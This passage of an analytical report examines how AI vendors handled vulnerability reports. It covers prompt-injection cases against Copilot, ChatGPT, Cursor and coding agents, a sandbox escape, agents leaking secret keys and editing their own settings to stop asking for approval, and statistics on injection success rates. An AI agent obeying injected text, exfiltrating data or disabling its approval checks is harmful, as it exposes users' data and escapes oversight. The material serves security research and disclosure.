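Microsoft's decisions on Copilot can be compared more broadly because several researchers have published both their reports and the company's answers. In early January 2026, the security engineer John Russell published four findings that Microsoft had closed. TecnetOne, an IT security company, describes them as direct and indirect prompt injections that revealed the system prompt, a way to bypass the upload filter's file-type restrictions by encoding files as text, and a way to run commands in the isolated Linux environment where Copilot executes code.

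Microsoft answered that none of this crossed a security boundary. The effects stayed within the user's own session, and nobody gained access to other people's data or higher privileges. Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude rejects the same inputs, so the behaviour is not unavoidable in language models. That is a good argument that Microsoft could address the behaviour, but it doesn't show who would be harmed. The system prompt finding was also unlikely to be accepted, because Microsoft's published rules do not treat extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability.

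Microsoft accepted four other reports that did reach a victim's data:

| Attack | Effect | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | A single email makes Copilot pass internal data to the sender | Early 2025 | By June 2025 |
| Reprompt | After one click on a link, the attacker's server keeps questioning the victim's Copilot, even if the victim closes the chat | August 2025 | January 2026 |
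| Copirate 365 | A shared document makes Copilot find and leak an email | October 2025 | March 2026 |
| CoSnitch | One click makes Copilot search connected email, files and calendars and send out what it finds | December 2025 | August 2026 |

*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Aim Security, a startup, found EchoLeak in January 2025 and contacted Microsoft. Varonis, a data-security company, found Reprompt and CoSnitch. Its *Reprompt* (2026) confirms the patch, and Windows Central (2026) gives the company's dates for the report and the fix. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) gives the dates for CoSnitch. Copirate 365 is also Rehberger's work.

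A working exploit may change a vendor's answer without showing its engineers how to repair the product. In each of these cases the finder had shown data leaving the victim's account, yet the shortest fix took over four months and the one for CoSnitch took about eight. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim, told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side" for EchoLeak. He attributed this partly to the flaw's novelty, since it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further issues in May.

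Microsoft's severity ratings for these reports were not low. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists two CVSS scores for EchoLeak, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the American standards agency NIST. Microsoft assumed damage beyond the vulnerable component and a small loss of integrity, while NIST assumed neither. Both entered "none" for user interaction, but according to Varonis, EchoLeak, unlike Reprompt, needed the victim to type something into Copilot. Microsoft apparently did not count normal use of the assistant as interaction, a question that its published rules leave open.

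Microsoft scored CoSnitch 8.8 in its advisory, rating the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability as high. Varonis had demonstrated stealing emails and planting memories, which justify at most 8.1 under the scoring formula. The rest of the score comes from availability, but nothing in Varonis's account puts Copilot out of action. Microsoft also labelled the vulnerability critical, although its severity table for AI flaws would rate it important because the victim must click a link. It gave the same label to SearchLeak, another one-click attack Varonis found, this one in the business version of Copilot. The Cloud Security Alliance describes SearchLeak as a chain of weaknesses that might each seem manageable alone.

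The CoSnitch advisory credits three finders, one of them a Microsoft employee, so its score may be based on more than Varonis's report. Even so, there is little evidence in these records that vendors count only the harm they have seen. If Microsoft underrates reports, it probably does so earlier, when it decides whether a behaviour is a vulnerability.

Comparing Russell's reports with the accepted ones cannot show whether a fuller exploit changes a vendor's answer. The reports concern different flaws, and Microsoft's stated rule that an attack must cross a boundary between users or privileges explains all the outcomes. A better test would be a case where a vendor refused one report of a behaviour and later accepted another report of the same behaviour.

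### A sandbox, an outgoing request and a Word document

Command execution comes closest to such a test. Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, also started by getting Copilot to run commands in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. Copilot normally refuses code that inspects the sandbox, but Lahav disguised it. He then gained full administrator rights inside the sandbox and escaped to the machine hosting it. In the finished attack, a malicious document lets an attacker type questions to the victim's Copilot and read the answers live. The vulnerability is CVE-2026-32193, with a score of 8.8.

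Lahav needed a way to gain administrator rights and a way out of the sandbox, and Russell had reported neither. This is therefore not a case of a better demonstration overturning the refusal of Russell's finding. Running commands inside a sandbox that holds is close to the sandbox's intended use, so Microsoft's answer to Russell was reasonable given what he had shown, although his report might have prompted someone with source code access to check how well the isolation worked.

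Rehberger's Copirate 365 reports are a counterexample to the claim that vendors wait for a full exploit. On 16 October 2025, he told Microsoft that web content displayed inside Copilot could contact an outside server. Microsoft confirmed on 12 November that it could reproduce this. A week later he sent the full exploit, in which a planted memory makes Copilot leak passwords in later conversations. Microsoft awarded the bounty in December, so the full exploit may still have influenced the payment.

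Microsoft also acted on planted memories, the problem OpenAI had set aside. In December 2025, it told Rehberger that it had fixed the problem in both the business and consumer versions of Copilot. He is unsure whether the consumer version ever had that flaw and a usable way to leak data at the same time, so Microsoft may have fixed it there without anyone showing lasting data theft. The fix was incomplete at best, because Varonis's CoSnitch report from the same month included another way to plant memories in consumer Copilot.

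A report to Microsoft can get a response without showing stolen data. The Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy hid text in a Word document that made Copilot halve the financial figures in a report it was drafting. Copilot also copied the hidden text into the new report, which could then infect any document drafted from it. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, he reported this on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft shipped several fixes.

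Like OpenAI's, those fixes dealt with the demonstration better than with the underlying flaw. Måløy's original wording stopped working in early April, but a reworded version worked. He reported it, and Microsoft opened a second case the next day. On 14 July Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, and by the following day Måløy had bypassed that too. He published after 144 days, instead of the usual 90, and withheld the exact wording.

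Måløy praises Microsoft's cooperation and does not accuse it of neglect. His explanation is that a model must read a text to judge whether it is safe, and by then the text has already influenced it. A new exploit could get Microsoft to open a new case within a day, but it could not provide a general fix.

### How much a before-and-after pair can prove

Comparing two reports of the same flaw is better than comparing unrelated reports, because the flaw stays roughly the same while the demonstration improves. But other things change too. OpenAI released ChatGPT's memory to the wider public in the month it fixed the Mac app, so many more people were about to be exposed. A different employee may have read the June report. Rehberger also had another month to work on the attack, and his second submission included a video of the whole sequence. A clearer report is easier to reproduce and to pass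 on to a product team, even if the harm it describes is no greater. The public record doesn't show how much each change affected OpenAI's answer.

How far OpenAI changed its mind is also unclear. After the exploit, OpenAI fixed the leak in the Mac app, but it had been treating that leak as a problem since 2023. Rehberger does not report that OpenAI reclassified the planting of memories, so the May finding may have kept its original label.

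It makes sense for vendors to change a rating when an exploit shows a new outcome, because that outcome is new information. This is a good reply to the charge that they respond only to harm, and GitLab's rules for rewarding later reporters are based on the same reasoning. A triager who graded every injection by the worst imaginable result would also have a queue of critical reports and no way to prioritize them.

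By the researchers' own accounts, a flaw does not automatically lead to the worst result. Rehberger's attack through web pages worked only some of the time in May 2024, and the version he built for June stopped working in July until he found a workaround. Varonis's first attempt to get data out of Copilot with Reprompt failed because a safeguard removed the secret from the outgoing request. Aim's team spent about three months analyzing Copilot before it had EchoLeak. Before that work, nobody outside Microsoft could say with confidence that a hostile email would lead to stolen files.

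Those three months also weaken the vendor's case, because Aim had to work out how the product worked, and Microsoft had built it. An engineer with the design documents may need only an afternoon to check whether an assistant can load an outside image or save a memory without asking. How far the reply excuses the vendor therefore depends on what the fuller exploit added. Lahav's exploit included a sandbox escape that Russell's report gave Microsoft no reason to expect. Rehberger's combined a leak OpenAI had known about for more than a year with a memory flaw he had reported the month before.

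## Cases where a working exploit was not enough

In several published disputes, the vendor saw the attack work, or could easily have reproduced it, and still rejected the report or left the flaw unfixed. The vendor's objection was usually about scope or the product's design, so better evidence would not have helped.

### The planted program in Cursor

Cursor is a coding assistant in which developers open a project folder and edit the code with AI. When the Windows version opened a project, it searched for Git, a tool that records changes to code, in several places, including the project folder itself. If a stranger had left a program there under Git's file name, Cursor ran it without warning the user or asking permission, and ran it again at intervals while the project stayed open. *Cursor 0day*, by Mindgard, the AI security company that found the flaw, demonstrates this with a renamed copy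 of the Windows calculator, which opened several times by itself.

Opening a calculator harms nobody, so strictly speaking this is a proof of concept. But the triager has to infer much less from it than from Ines's "pineapple". An attacker who can start a calculator this way can start any program with the user's rights, without having to discover a further step. The attack also doesn't involve a language model, so it doesn't vary from run to run as a prompt injection does.

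Mindgard found the flaw on 15 December 2025 and reported it the same day to the address in Cursor's security.txt file. When no confirmation came, it wrote again and asked publicly for a contact. Cursor's head of security eventually replied that an automation failure had kept the report from reaching HackerOne, and invited Mindgard to resubmit it to Cursor's private bounty. The new report was marked informative and out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reopened it, reproduced the behaviour and confirmed that Cursor had the details. Mindgard then heard nothing more. It published on 14 July 2026, 211 days after its first email, with the flaw still present in the latest version it had tested. Cursor had many chances to ship a fix, since Mindgard counts more than 70 new versions in one passage and at least 197 in another.

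Cursor stood by its decision on scope in its reply, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026). It works under what it calls a "shared responsibility model", in which customers decide which projects, prompts and tools to bring into Cursor. It accepted blame for not answering Mindgard promptly, but argued that the practical risk was small because the attack works only on Windows and only if the folder already contains a program with exactly the right name. The attacker chooses that name, however, so the attack mainly depends on a developer opening a stranger's project, which is normal with public code. Cursor pointed customers worried about hostile projects to Workspace Trust, a setting that, when switched on, opens untrusted folders in a restricted mode.

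Cursor did fix the flaw, though the date of the fix is less clear. In August 2026 it added to its statement that it no longer looks for Git in the open folder, and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a customer cites press reports in which a spokesperson said the company had addressed the issue on 13 July. The customer's employer had paused its use of Cursor, and the customer could find no official notice to show the security team. Cursor replied that it had changed how the program finds Git, in addition to offering Workspace Trust. If the 13 July date is right, the fix came seven months after the demonstration and one day before Mindgard published. If Cursor knew Mindgard was about to publish, the timing suggests that the prospect of publicity influenced it more than the demonstration did.

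Outsiders rated the flaw much higher than Cursor did. VulnCheck, a company that catalogues vulnerabilities, gave it a CVE number on 17 July. VulnCheck's entry, *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), has a CVSS score of 8.8, which is rated "high". VulnCheck describes the attack as needing no user interaction but scored user interaction as "required", presumably because somebody has to open the folder. If it had chosen "none", the score would have been 9.8, which is rated "critical".

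HackerOne's analysts reproduced the flaw, but this changed nothing for months because its existence was never in dispute. A triager who follows CERT/CC's order checks scope before credibility, so even a sound exploit doesn't help a report that is out of scope.

### Flaws that vendors call intended

Microsoft gave a similar answer about Copilot Chat, the programming assistant made by its subsidiary GitHub. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes how the names of files in a project became part of Copilot's prompt, so a file name could contain an instruction. In the demonstration, a user asked Copilot something trivial, and it instead followed the file's instructions, ran a script from the project and sent a file's contents to an outside server. The attack did not work every time, and Tenable itself rated the flaw's severity as only medium.

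Tenable needed four weeks to find someone who would take the report. GitHub insisted on its HackerOne portal, which Tenable said it could not use. On 6 August 2025 Tenable noticed that the project's security instructions told reporters to contact Microsoft, which opened a case the same day. Microsoft asked for screenshots or a video that day and again on 12 August. Tenable did not see these messages until September, and then sent a video of the attack working in a recent version. On 3 October Microsoft replied that this was not a security vulnerability because the behaviour matched the intended design of Workspace Trust, which is also in Visual Studio Code, the program that hosts Copilot.

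Microsoft could have given that answer in August, because it objected to the design, and the written report already described the relevant behaviour. Asking for a video was a reasonable way to confirm the facts, but it had no bearing on why Microsoft refused. If somebody had asked the design question first, Tenable would have lost less time and could have argued about the design. After seeing Tenable's draft, Microsoft said it was passing the data to its engineers, so the case may not have ended there, but Tenable's advisory states that no fix will come.

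A larger dispute concerned the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to let AI assistants work with other software. In one kind of connection, the application runs a command from its settings to start a helper program on the same computer, then exchanges messages with it. According to anim.hr, a company site that summarised the dispute, the command runs even if no working helper starts and the application reports an error. Anyone who can influence the setting can therefore run commands on that computer.

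OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes four families of attack that exploit this problem. Some use web interfaces that require no login, and others use hostile text to steer a coding assistant. The company ran commands on six live production platforms, which showed that the problem was more than theoretical. It also submitted a harmless test entry, made to look malicious, to 11 directories of MCP software, and nine accepted it.

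OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to anim.hr, and published about 14 weeks later. Anthropic called the behaviour expected. In its view the design is a secure default, and developers who build on it must check what they pass to it. It updated its documentation but did not change the protocol. Anthropic did not object when OX said it would publish.

This left each affected product to protect itself. OX lists ten of them with severity ratings of high or critical. At publication, three had a patch and one had a warning, while the other six appear only as "reported". OX argued that one change by Anthropic would have protected everybody at once. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that sides with OX, lists its four proposals:

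- run only programs declared in advance in a manifest, never free-form commands
- block high-risk programs by default through a list of permitted commands
- make developers switch on a clearly labelled dangerous mode before commands can vary
- require marketplaces to carry manifests signed by verified developers

OX's own evidence weakens part of this argument. Upsonic, one of the ten products OX cites, already had a list of permitted commands, and OX got around it. The dangerous mode looks more promising because it would keep legitimate uses working and force the developer to make a choice. OX's figures for the scale of the problem also vary widely in quality. The 150 million in its headline are downloads, and a download is exposed only if an outsider can influence the command. OX found about 7,000 servers open to the public.

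### Whether trusting a folder means accepting the risk

Cursor and Microsoft both reasoned that a user who opens a project in the editor has vouched for it. This argument has some merit, because programming tools exist to run code, and a project's build steps and tests do whatever their author wrote. Nobody can protect a developer who downloads a hostile program and runs it on purpose. If vendors paid for such reports, anyone could produce an endless number of them by writing malicious scripts and running them. Anthropic reasons the same way about Claude Code when it holds users responsible for files they let the agent edit without asking.

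The argument is weaker when the user has only opened the folder. Developers often open unfamiliar code to find out whether they should trust it, and Cursor ran the planted program before they could read a line. It didn't ask them first, so it is hard to say what they had accepted. Users also gained nothing from the behaviour, since Cursor can still find Git after the repair. Someone may reasonably accept a risk that comes with a useful feature, but this one came from a bad search order. Workspace Trust would have blocked the attack, but only for customers who already had it switched on.

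Microsoft has the better case over Copilot Chat, because Copilot asks for approval before it takes some actions. Tenable acknowledges this but adds that people may approve steps quickly without understanding them, and that an assistant might plausibly suggest running a setup script. Copilot asks for approval without telling the user that it proposed the script because a stranger put an instruction in a file name, so the user has every reason to think the proposal came from Copilot's own judgement. Microsoft's reply also discussed a user who adds a malicious file by hand, but Tenable had pointed out that an attacker could put the file into a public project before the victim copies it.

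Another finding from the same summer suggests which attacks Microsoft treats as vulnerabilities. Rehberger got GitHub Copilot to edit its own settings so that it stopped asking for approval and could then run any command. That flaw received a CVE number, CVE-2025-53773. The two outcomes are consistent if Microsoft counts attacks that remove the approval step as vulnerabilities, but not attacks that get the user to approve. That rule is coherent, but much of the product's security then depends on how carefully people read approval requests, even after seeing many in one afternoon.

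The idea of user trust does not apply well to MCP, because the victim has not chosen to trust anything when an attacker types a command into an open web interface. Anthropic's answer holds the application's developer responsible, which is a fair way to assign blame. Most programming languages have a function that runs system commands, and nobody reports the function itself as a vulnerability. But when the developers of ten products make the same mistake, the default is probably a poor one, whatever it is called. Anthropic uses the label "expected behaviour" to assign responsibility for the bug. It could agree with OX that the default needs changing and still deny that it is a vulnerability.

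### Rewards without a public warning

Vendors sometimes pay for an exploit without telling users about it. The main example is Comment and Control, an attack from April 2026 that worked against coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* credits the attack to the security engineer Aonan Guan, with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University.

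The agents run on GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated tasks when, for example, somebody proposes a change to a project or comments on it. They read text that strangers can write, and they have access to the project's secret keys. Guan put instructions into that text, and the agents published the keys as comments on GitHub, where an attacker could read them without needing a server.

| Agent | Where the hostile text was | Reward |
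|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Title of a proposed change | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Comments on an issue | $1,337 |
| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | Hidden part of an issue's description | $500 |

The list of rewards comes from anim.hr. In a write-up reposted by ThreatCluster, Guan confirms Google's payment and describes GitHub's agent as the best defended of the three. GitHub had added filters on what the agent could see, a scan for leaked secrets and a network firewall, but Guan got past all of them.

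These are small sums for stolen keys. Anthropic's $100 is the amount 0DIN lists for a leaked system prompt, while anim.hr reports a critical CVSS score of 9.4 for the attack, without naming who assigned it. One possible reason for a lower assessment is that exposure depends on how each project sets up its tasks. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from tasks triggered by an outsider's proposed change, according to a press article reposted at diyhaven858.wasmer.app. A project can choose a different trigger that makes the secrets available, and an attacker would have to find a project that had done so. That would justify lowering the severity somewhat, but hardly to nothing.

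This does not justify the companies' silence. According to anim.hr, none of the three issued a CVE number or a public advisory, so a project still running an older version of one of these agents has no reference number to look up and no notice to check its settings. The customer on Cursor's forum had the same difficulty, and a company stopped using the product because its security team could not confirm a fix that probably existed. Guan considers the deeper problem to be the design, in which an agent handles strangers' text in the same place where it holds powerful tools and secret keys. If he is right, an agent's users need to know about this design as well as any patch.

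This case is mixed evidence that vendors underrate vulnerability reports until shown a working exploit. All three vendors accepted the exploit as valid, as that claim would predict. But a vendor can pay a researcher and still decide that the flaw does not warrant a public warning, and outsiders cannot see how it made that decision.

### Flaws still open at the deadline

In August 2025 Rehberger published a flaw in an AI product nearly every day, mostly in coding agents. He had reported all of them to the vendors first. Willison (2025) summarised the first 15 posts in *The Summer of Johann* and wrote that some vendors had fixed the flaws, but that in "an alarming number of cases" they had not done so within 90 or 120 days. Rehberger's announcement, Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), gives more weight to the many vendors that fixed their flaws quickly, some within days. Both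 descriptions can be true, but neither gives a count of fixed and unfixed flaws.

Counting posts would be misleading anyway, because the first 15 cover ten products, and eight of those posts are about only three (Devin, Google's Jules and OpenHands, all agents that write code with little supervision). One vendor that did nothing could account for three unfixed flaws. The outcomes that Willison's list does give are favourable to the vendors. He marks the flaw in Amp, another coding agent, as fixed, and those in Cursor and GitHub Copilot had received CVE numbers.

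Willison thinks most of the flaws that stayed open did so because a fix would have made the tool much less useful, and that some of the systems are "simply insecure as designed". Jules, for example, had unrestricted access to the internet, which let an attacker's text turn it into a remote-controlled machine. A coding agent is less useful if it cannot download anything, so the vendor has to choose between usefulness and security. Even a complete exploit does not make that choice easier, although it makes the risk of leaving the flaw open clearer.

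Other flaws in the series were easier to fix. ChatGPT's check on image addresses, which OpenAI had introduced after Rehberger's earlier reports, approved a whole cloud-storage domain where anyone can rent space and read the access logs. Claude Code asked for permission before most commands but had approved a handful of network tools in advance, which could leak data through the addresses they looked up. In both products, the vendor could shorten the list of approved domains or tools without taking much away from users. Willison's explanation would not excuse leaving a flaw of this kind open for 120 days.

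Whether 120 days is long depends on the standard. From 2027, Anthropic's new deadline for serious bugs in other companies' software will be 30 days. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the reason is that AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. That reasoning applies equally to flaws in AI products, and Cursor took seven times as long as the deadline allows.

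Long waits were still common in late 2026. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens of vulnerabilities in software built on MCP and got past security checks in software from Amazon Web Services. Five vulnerabilities that the firm had made public had fixes, while many that it had reported privately were still waiting for them. Researchers usually hold back publication until a fix exists, so the fixes may well have come first, and the difference doesn't show that publicity gets flaws fixed.

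### Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral went further than any of these researchers and entered the systems of a vendor, Anthropic. Four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency, a US federal body that has since closed, had founded the company a few months earlier. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents got in through ordinary third-party software for sales, personnel and administration. The agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

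Here, AI carried out the attack, but the weak points were in office software that many companies use, not in an AI system. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bounty programme, though, so the case shows how an AI vendor responds when nobody can doubt the proof.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems but disputed nearly everything else. It said the intruders had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security. The fullest account of the dispute is in Chinese, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026),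 which draws on the Washington Post's reporting. It adds that Anthropic complained that Cathedral had not fully followed the bounty rules or disclosed everything it did, and that it had turned to the third-party tools only after failing for several days to break into Anthropic's own software. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum.

The complete demonstration settled whether the weakness existed, but it started arguments about how serious the weakness was and whether Cathedral had gone too far to prove it. The second argument follows almost directly from Anthropic's rules, which require a working proof but limit how far a researcher may go to get one. Cathedral could not set up a test copy of Anthropic's personnel system, so it had no equivalent of Ines's second test account. If it had stopped before entering the system, it could not have known what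 the weakness exposed, and once inside it was looking at real people's salaries.

Anthropic's actions suggest that it took the matter more seriously than its public remarks imply. It closed the access routes, informed federal officials and switched off the affected software until the suppliers had confirmed a fix. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Washington Post's invitation. He thought the problem was significant. In his view, managing outside software is hard for everyone, but Anthropic could have done it better. Vendors write public descriptions of flaws partly for customers and the press, so these may differ from the ratings their engineers use.

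### Who publishes these disputes

Nearly every account in this section comes from somebody who benefits from attention. Mindgard sells security testing for AI systems. OX's post about its findings also announced that its own product now detects the problem. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the American government. Alt Security's findings reached the press within days of Anthropic's stock-market debut. Rehberger's motive is more public-spirited, but it also affects what he writes about. According to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), one aim of his series was to expose unresponsive vendors so that they would act.

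The security companies' interest in publicising these cases does not make the facts wrong. Cursor acknowledged the behaviour that Mindgard described and later removed it, Anthropic confirmed the intrusion, and Tenable gives dates for each of Microsoft's messages. These cases are enough to refute the idea that a working exploit always persuades a vendor. The bias matters much more for any claim about how often vendors reject one, because a security company gains little from publicising a flaw that is fixed within a week. Vendors have an interest in playing flaws down, as Cursor's remark about the attacker needing the right file name shows.

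While Mindgard was waiting, Cursor fixed another flaw that attracted less notice. Hostile text could make the AI agent alter Git's settings and later run code outside its sandbox. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26268*, an entry from Croatia's computer emergency team, scores the flaw 8.0 and lists version 2.5 as the fix. VibecodedThis dates the fix to February 2026, two months before the flaw became public. According to the CVSS entries, it was harder to exploit than Mindgard's because the attack was more complex and required high privileges. But it broke out of a sandbox that Cursor had promised would hold, while Mindgard's attack came from a folder that Cursor expected its customers to vet.

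## Confirming a flaw that works only some of the time

A triager can reject a real flaw in good faith after running the attack and seeing nothing happen. Google described this problem in December 2024, in a review of the first year of its generative AI bounties. Its staff sometimes couldn't reproduce the behaviour even from a well-written report with a clear screen recording. After a failed attempt, they couldn't know whether they had made a mistake, whether the report was wrong, or whether the behaviour happens "about once every hundred times" and they should keep trying. Google's newer programme has the same difficulty, because the indirect prompt injections it covers often fail.

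### Why the same attack gives different results

Part of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes its answer piece by piece and usually draws each piece at random from several likely candidates, a process called sampling. The same email from Ines can therefore produce different summaries even when nothing else changes.

A flaw can also seem intermittent because the reporter's set-up differs from the triager's. Google found that closely related models can respond differently in subtle ways, and that further training can make a flaw disappear and later reappear. A product may also switch models without the reporter noticing. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the model's pre-release tests, Anthropic says that an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over when a filter detects certain cybersecurity content. In one coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the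 requests that received a valid response, and 9.77% of the attacks on it succeeded. None succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A researcher who had found one of the successful attacks would naturally report it as a flaw in Fable 5.1, and a triager who sent the same text straight to that model might never see it work.

A model's settings can also change how often an attack works, and specialists sometimes get them wrong. Gray Swan, a security firm that tests models for Anthropic, labelled some runs as "without thinking", meaning that the model answered without reasoning first, but a change in the default settings had switched thinking on. The wrong labels reached earlier system cards before Gray Swan found the error. In the corrected results for Opus 5, when the model operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded in 3.57% of attempts without thinking and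 0.18% with it.

A reporter usually can't see the system prompt, which the vendor may change at any time. Copying the reporter's messages doesn't recreate a long conversation, because the model also reads its own earlier replies, which vary. The position of the hostile text can matter as well. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) covers 20 scenarios in which the text reached an agent at the first turn of its work or up to four turns later. The attack succeeded in 12 of the 20 scenarios at the first turn, four at the second, two at the third and none after that. Success fell mainly because the agent often finished its task before it reached the text. If a triager tests such an attack with a longer task, the agent may never read the hostile text.

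### How many attempts are enough

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the others. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| True success rate | Chance of a success in 5 attempts | In 10 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
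| 1% | 5% | 10% | 299 |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 59 |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 29 |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | 9 |
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | 5 |

For low rates, the number in the last column is roughly three divided by the rate. A triager who gives up after ten attempts has about a 90% chance of missing Google's flaw, which works once in a hundred attempts.

How much a failed reproduction counts against a report depends on how often the flaw would work if it were real. Suppose a triager thinks a report has a 50% chance of being true before testing it. If the flaw would work in 30% of attempts, ten failures reduce that chance to under 3%. If it would work in only 1% of attempts, the same ten failures reduce it only to 47%. A reporter who writes "this worked in 6 of 20 attempts" instead of "this works" therefore gives the triager a rate to test.

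A recording of a working exploit proves that the attack can succeed under the conditions in the video, but gives little information about how often it does. Even if the researcher tried only once, a flaw with a 5% success rate would produce the same recording one time in 20. Usually the vendor doesn't know how many failed attempts came first, and so can conclude only that the success rate is above zero.

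Researchers often make an attack work more consistently as they develop it into a fuller exploit. If a vendor changes its answer after seeing that exploit, it may be because its engineers can finally reproduce the behaviour.

### From one test account to 100,000 inboxes

An attacker doesn't need an injection to work on any particular person. Anthropic points out in the Fable 5.1 system card that someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the email would compromise ten of them on average, and the chance of compromising none would be less than one in 20,000. If the attacker sent it to 100,000 people whose assistants all read it, there would be 1,000 victims on average, and the actual number would usually fall between about 940 and 1,060.

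The average number of victims doesn't depend on the attempts being independent, but the narrow range around it does. If a mail provider learns to recognise the email, it may block all the remaining copies at once. The risk may also vary widely between users. A rate of 1% could mean that the attack works half the time on the 2% of users who have certain settings, and never on anyone else. The attacker still gets about 1,000 victims, but a triager whose test account has the safe settings could make 299 attempts, or 3,000, without a single success, because extra attempts reduce sampling error but don't correct for testing the wrong configuration.

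### A 50% requirement tested with ten attempts

OpenAI's safety bounty requires a hijack of a victim's agent to work at least half the time. Suppose a triager checks this by making ten attempts and accepts the report if five or more succeed. The triager would then accept flaws at the following rates:

| True success rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 30% | 15% |
| 40% | 37% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 60% | 83% |
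| 70% | 95% |

A flaw with a success rate of exactly 50%, the minimum required, would fail the test 38% of the time, while one with a much lower rate would sometimes pass. With 100 attempts, a flaw with a 30% success rate would almost never pass, and one with a 60% rate would pass about 98% of the time. A flaw at exactly 50% would still pass only about half the time.

A ten-attempt test is also easy to manipulate if the vendor relies on the reporter's count. A researcher with a flaw that works 30% of the time could run five batches of ten and submit the best one, which would have about a 56% chance of passing. This can happen without dishonesty, because people normally keep adjusting an attack until they get a good run and then report that run. The vendor can avoid the problem by making its own attempts, provided it has the right model and settings.

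### Measured success rates

Anthropic has published more than its competitors about how repeated attempts affect an attack's success rate. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 and that Google and Meta did not show how success grew with more attempts. The table below uses three sets of results for Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks. VentureBeat gives the figures for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, without safeguards. The Fable 5 figures, from the Fable 5.1 system card, come from a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The last column applies the formula above to the single-attempt success rate.

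| Model | One attempt | After repeated attempts | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% after 15 | 9% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts and badly for 100 or more. An average rate of 4.7% can combine scenarios in which attacks often work with others in which they almost never do. Attacks in the first group succeed early, and repeating attacks in the second adds few successes.

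Newer models do better on the same kind of test. Fable 5.1's attack success rate on the newer benchmark was 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after 15. The rate after 15 attempts was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which was released later in September, reports that the model performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, and reports that most of its remaining weakness on a Gray Swan benchmark appeared when it operated a computer through its screen.

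OpenAI has since published results for GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), direct attacks worked on the Sol version about 0.05% of the time, while attacks hidden in outside content worked on average 2.94% to 3.77% of the time, depending on the version. Rates of a few per cent are therefore normal for current models in vendors' own tests, and a triager would need around 100 attempts to be reasonably sure of seeing a flaw that works 3% of the time.

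*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which people tried to make agents take a harmful action and hide it from the user. The competition had 464 participants, who made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models (Dziemian, 2026). Success rates ranged from 0.5% of about 12,000 chats for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% of about 19,600 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each rate is the number of successes divided by all chats with that model, including those in which someone tried an idea that failed, so it doesn't measure how often a finished attack works when repeated. A text that succeeded against Opus 4.5 might work far more often than 0.5% of the time when somebody sends it again.

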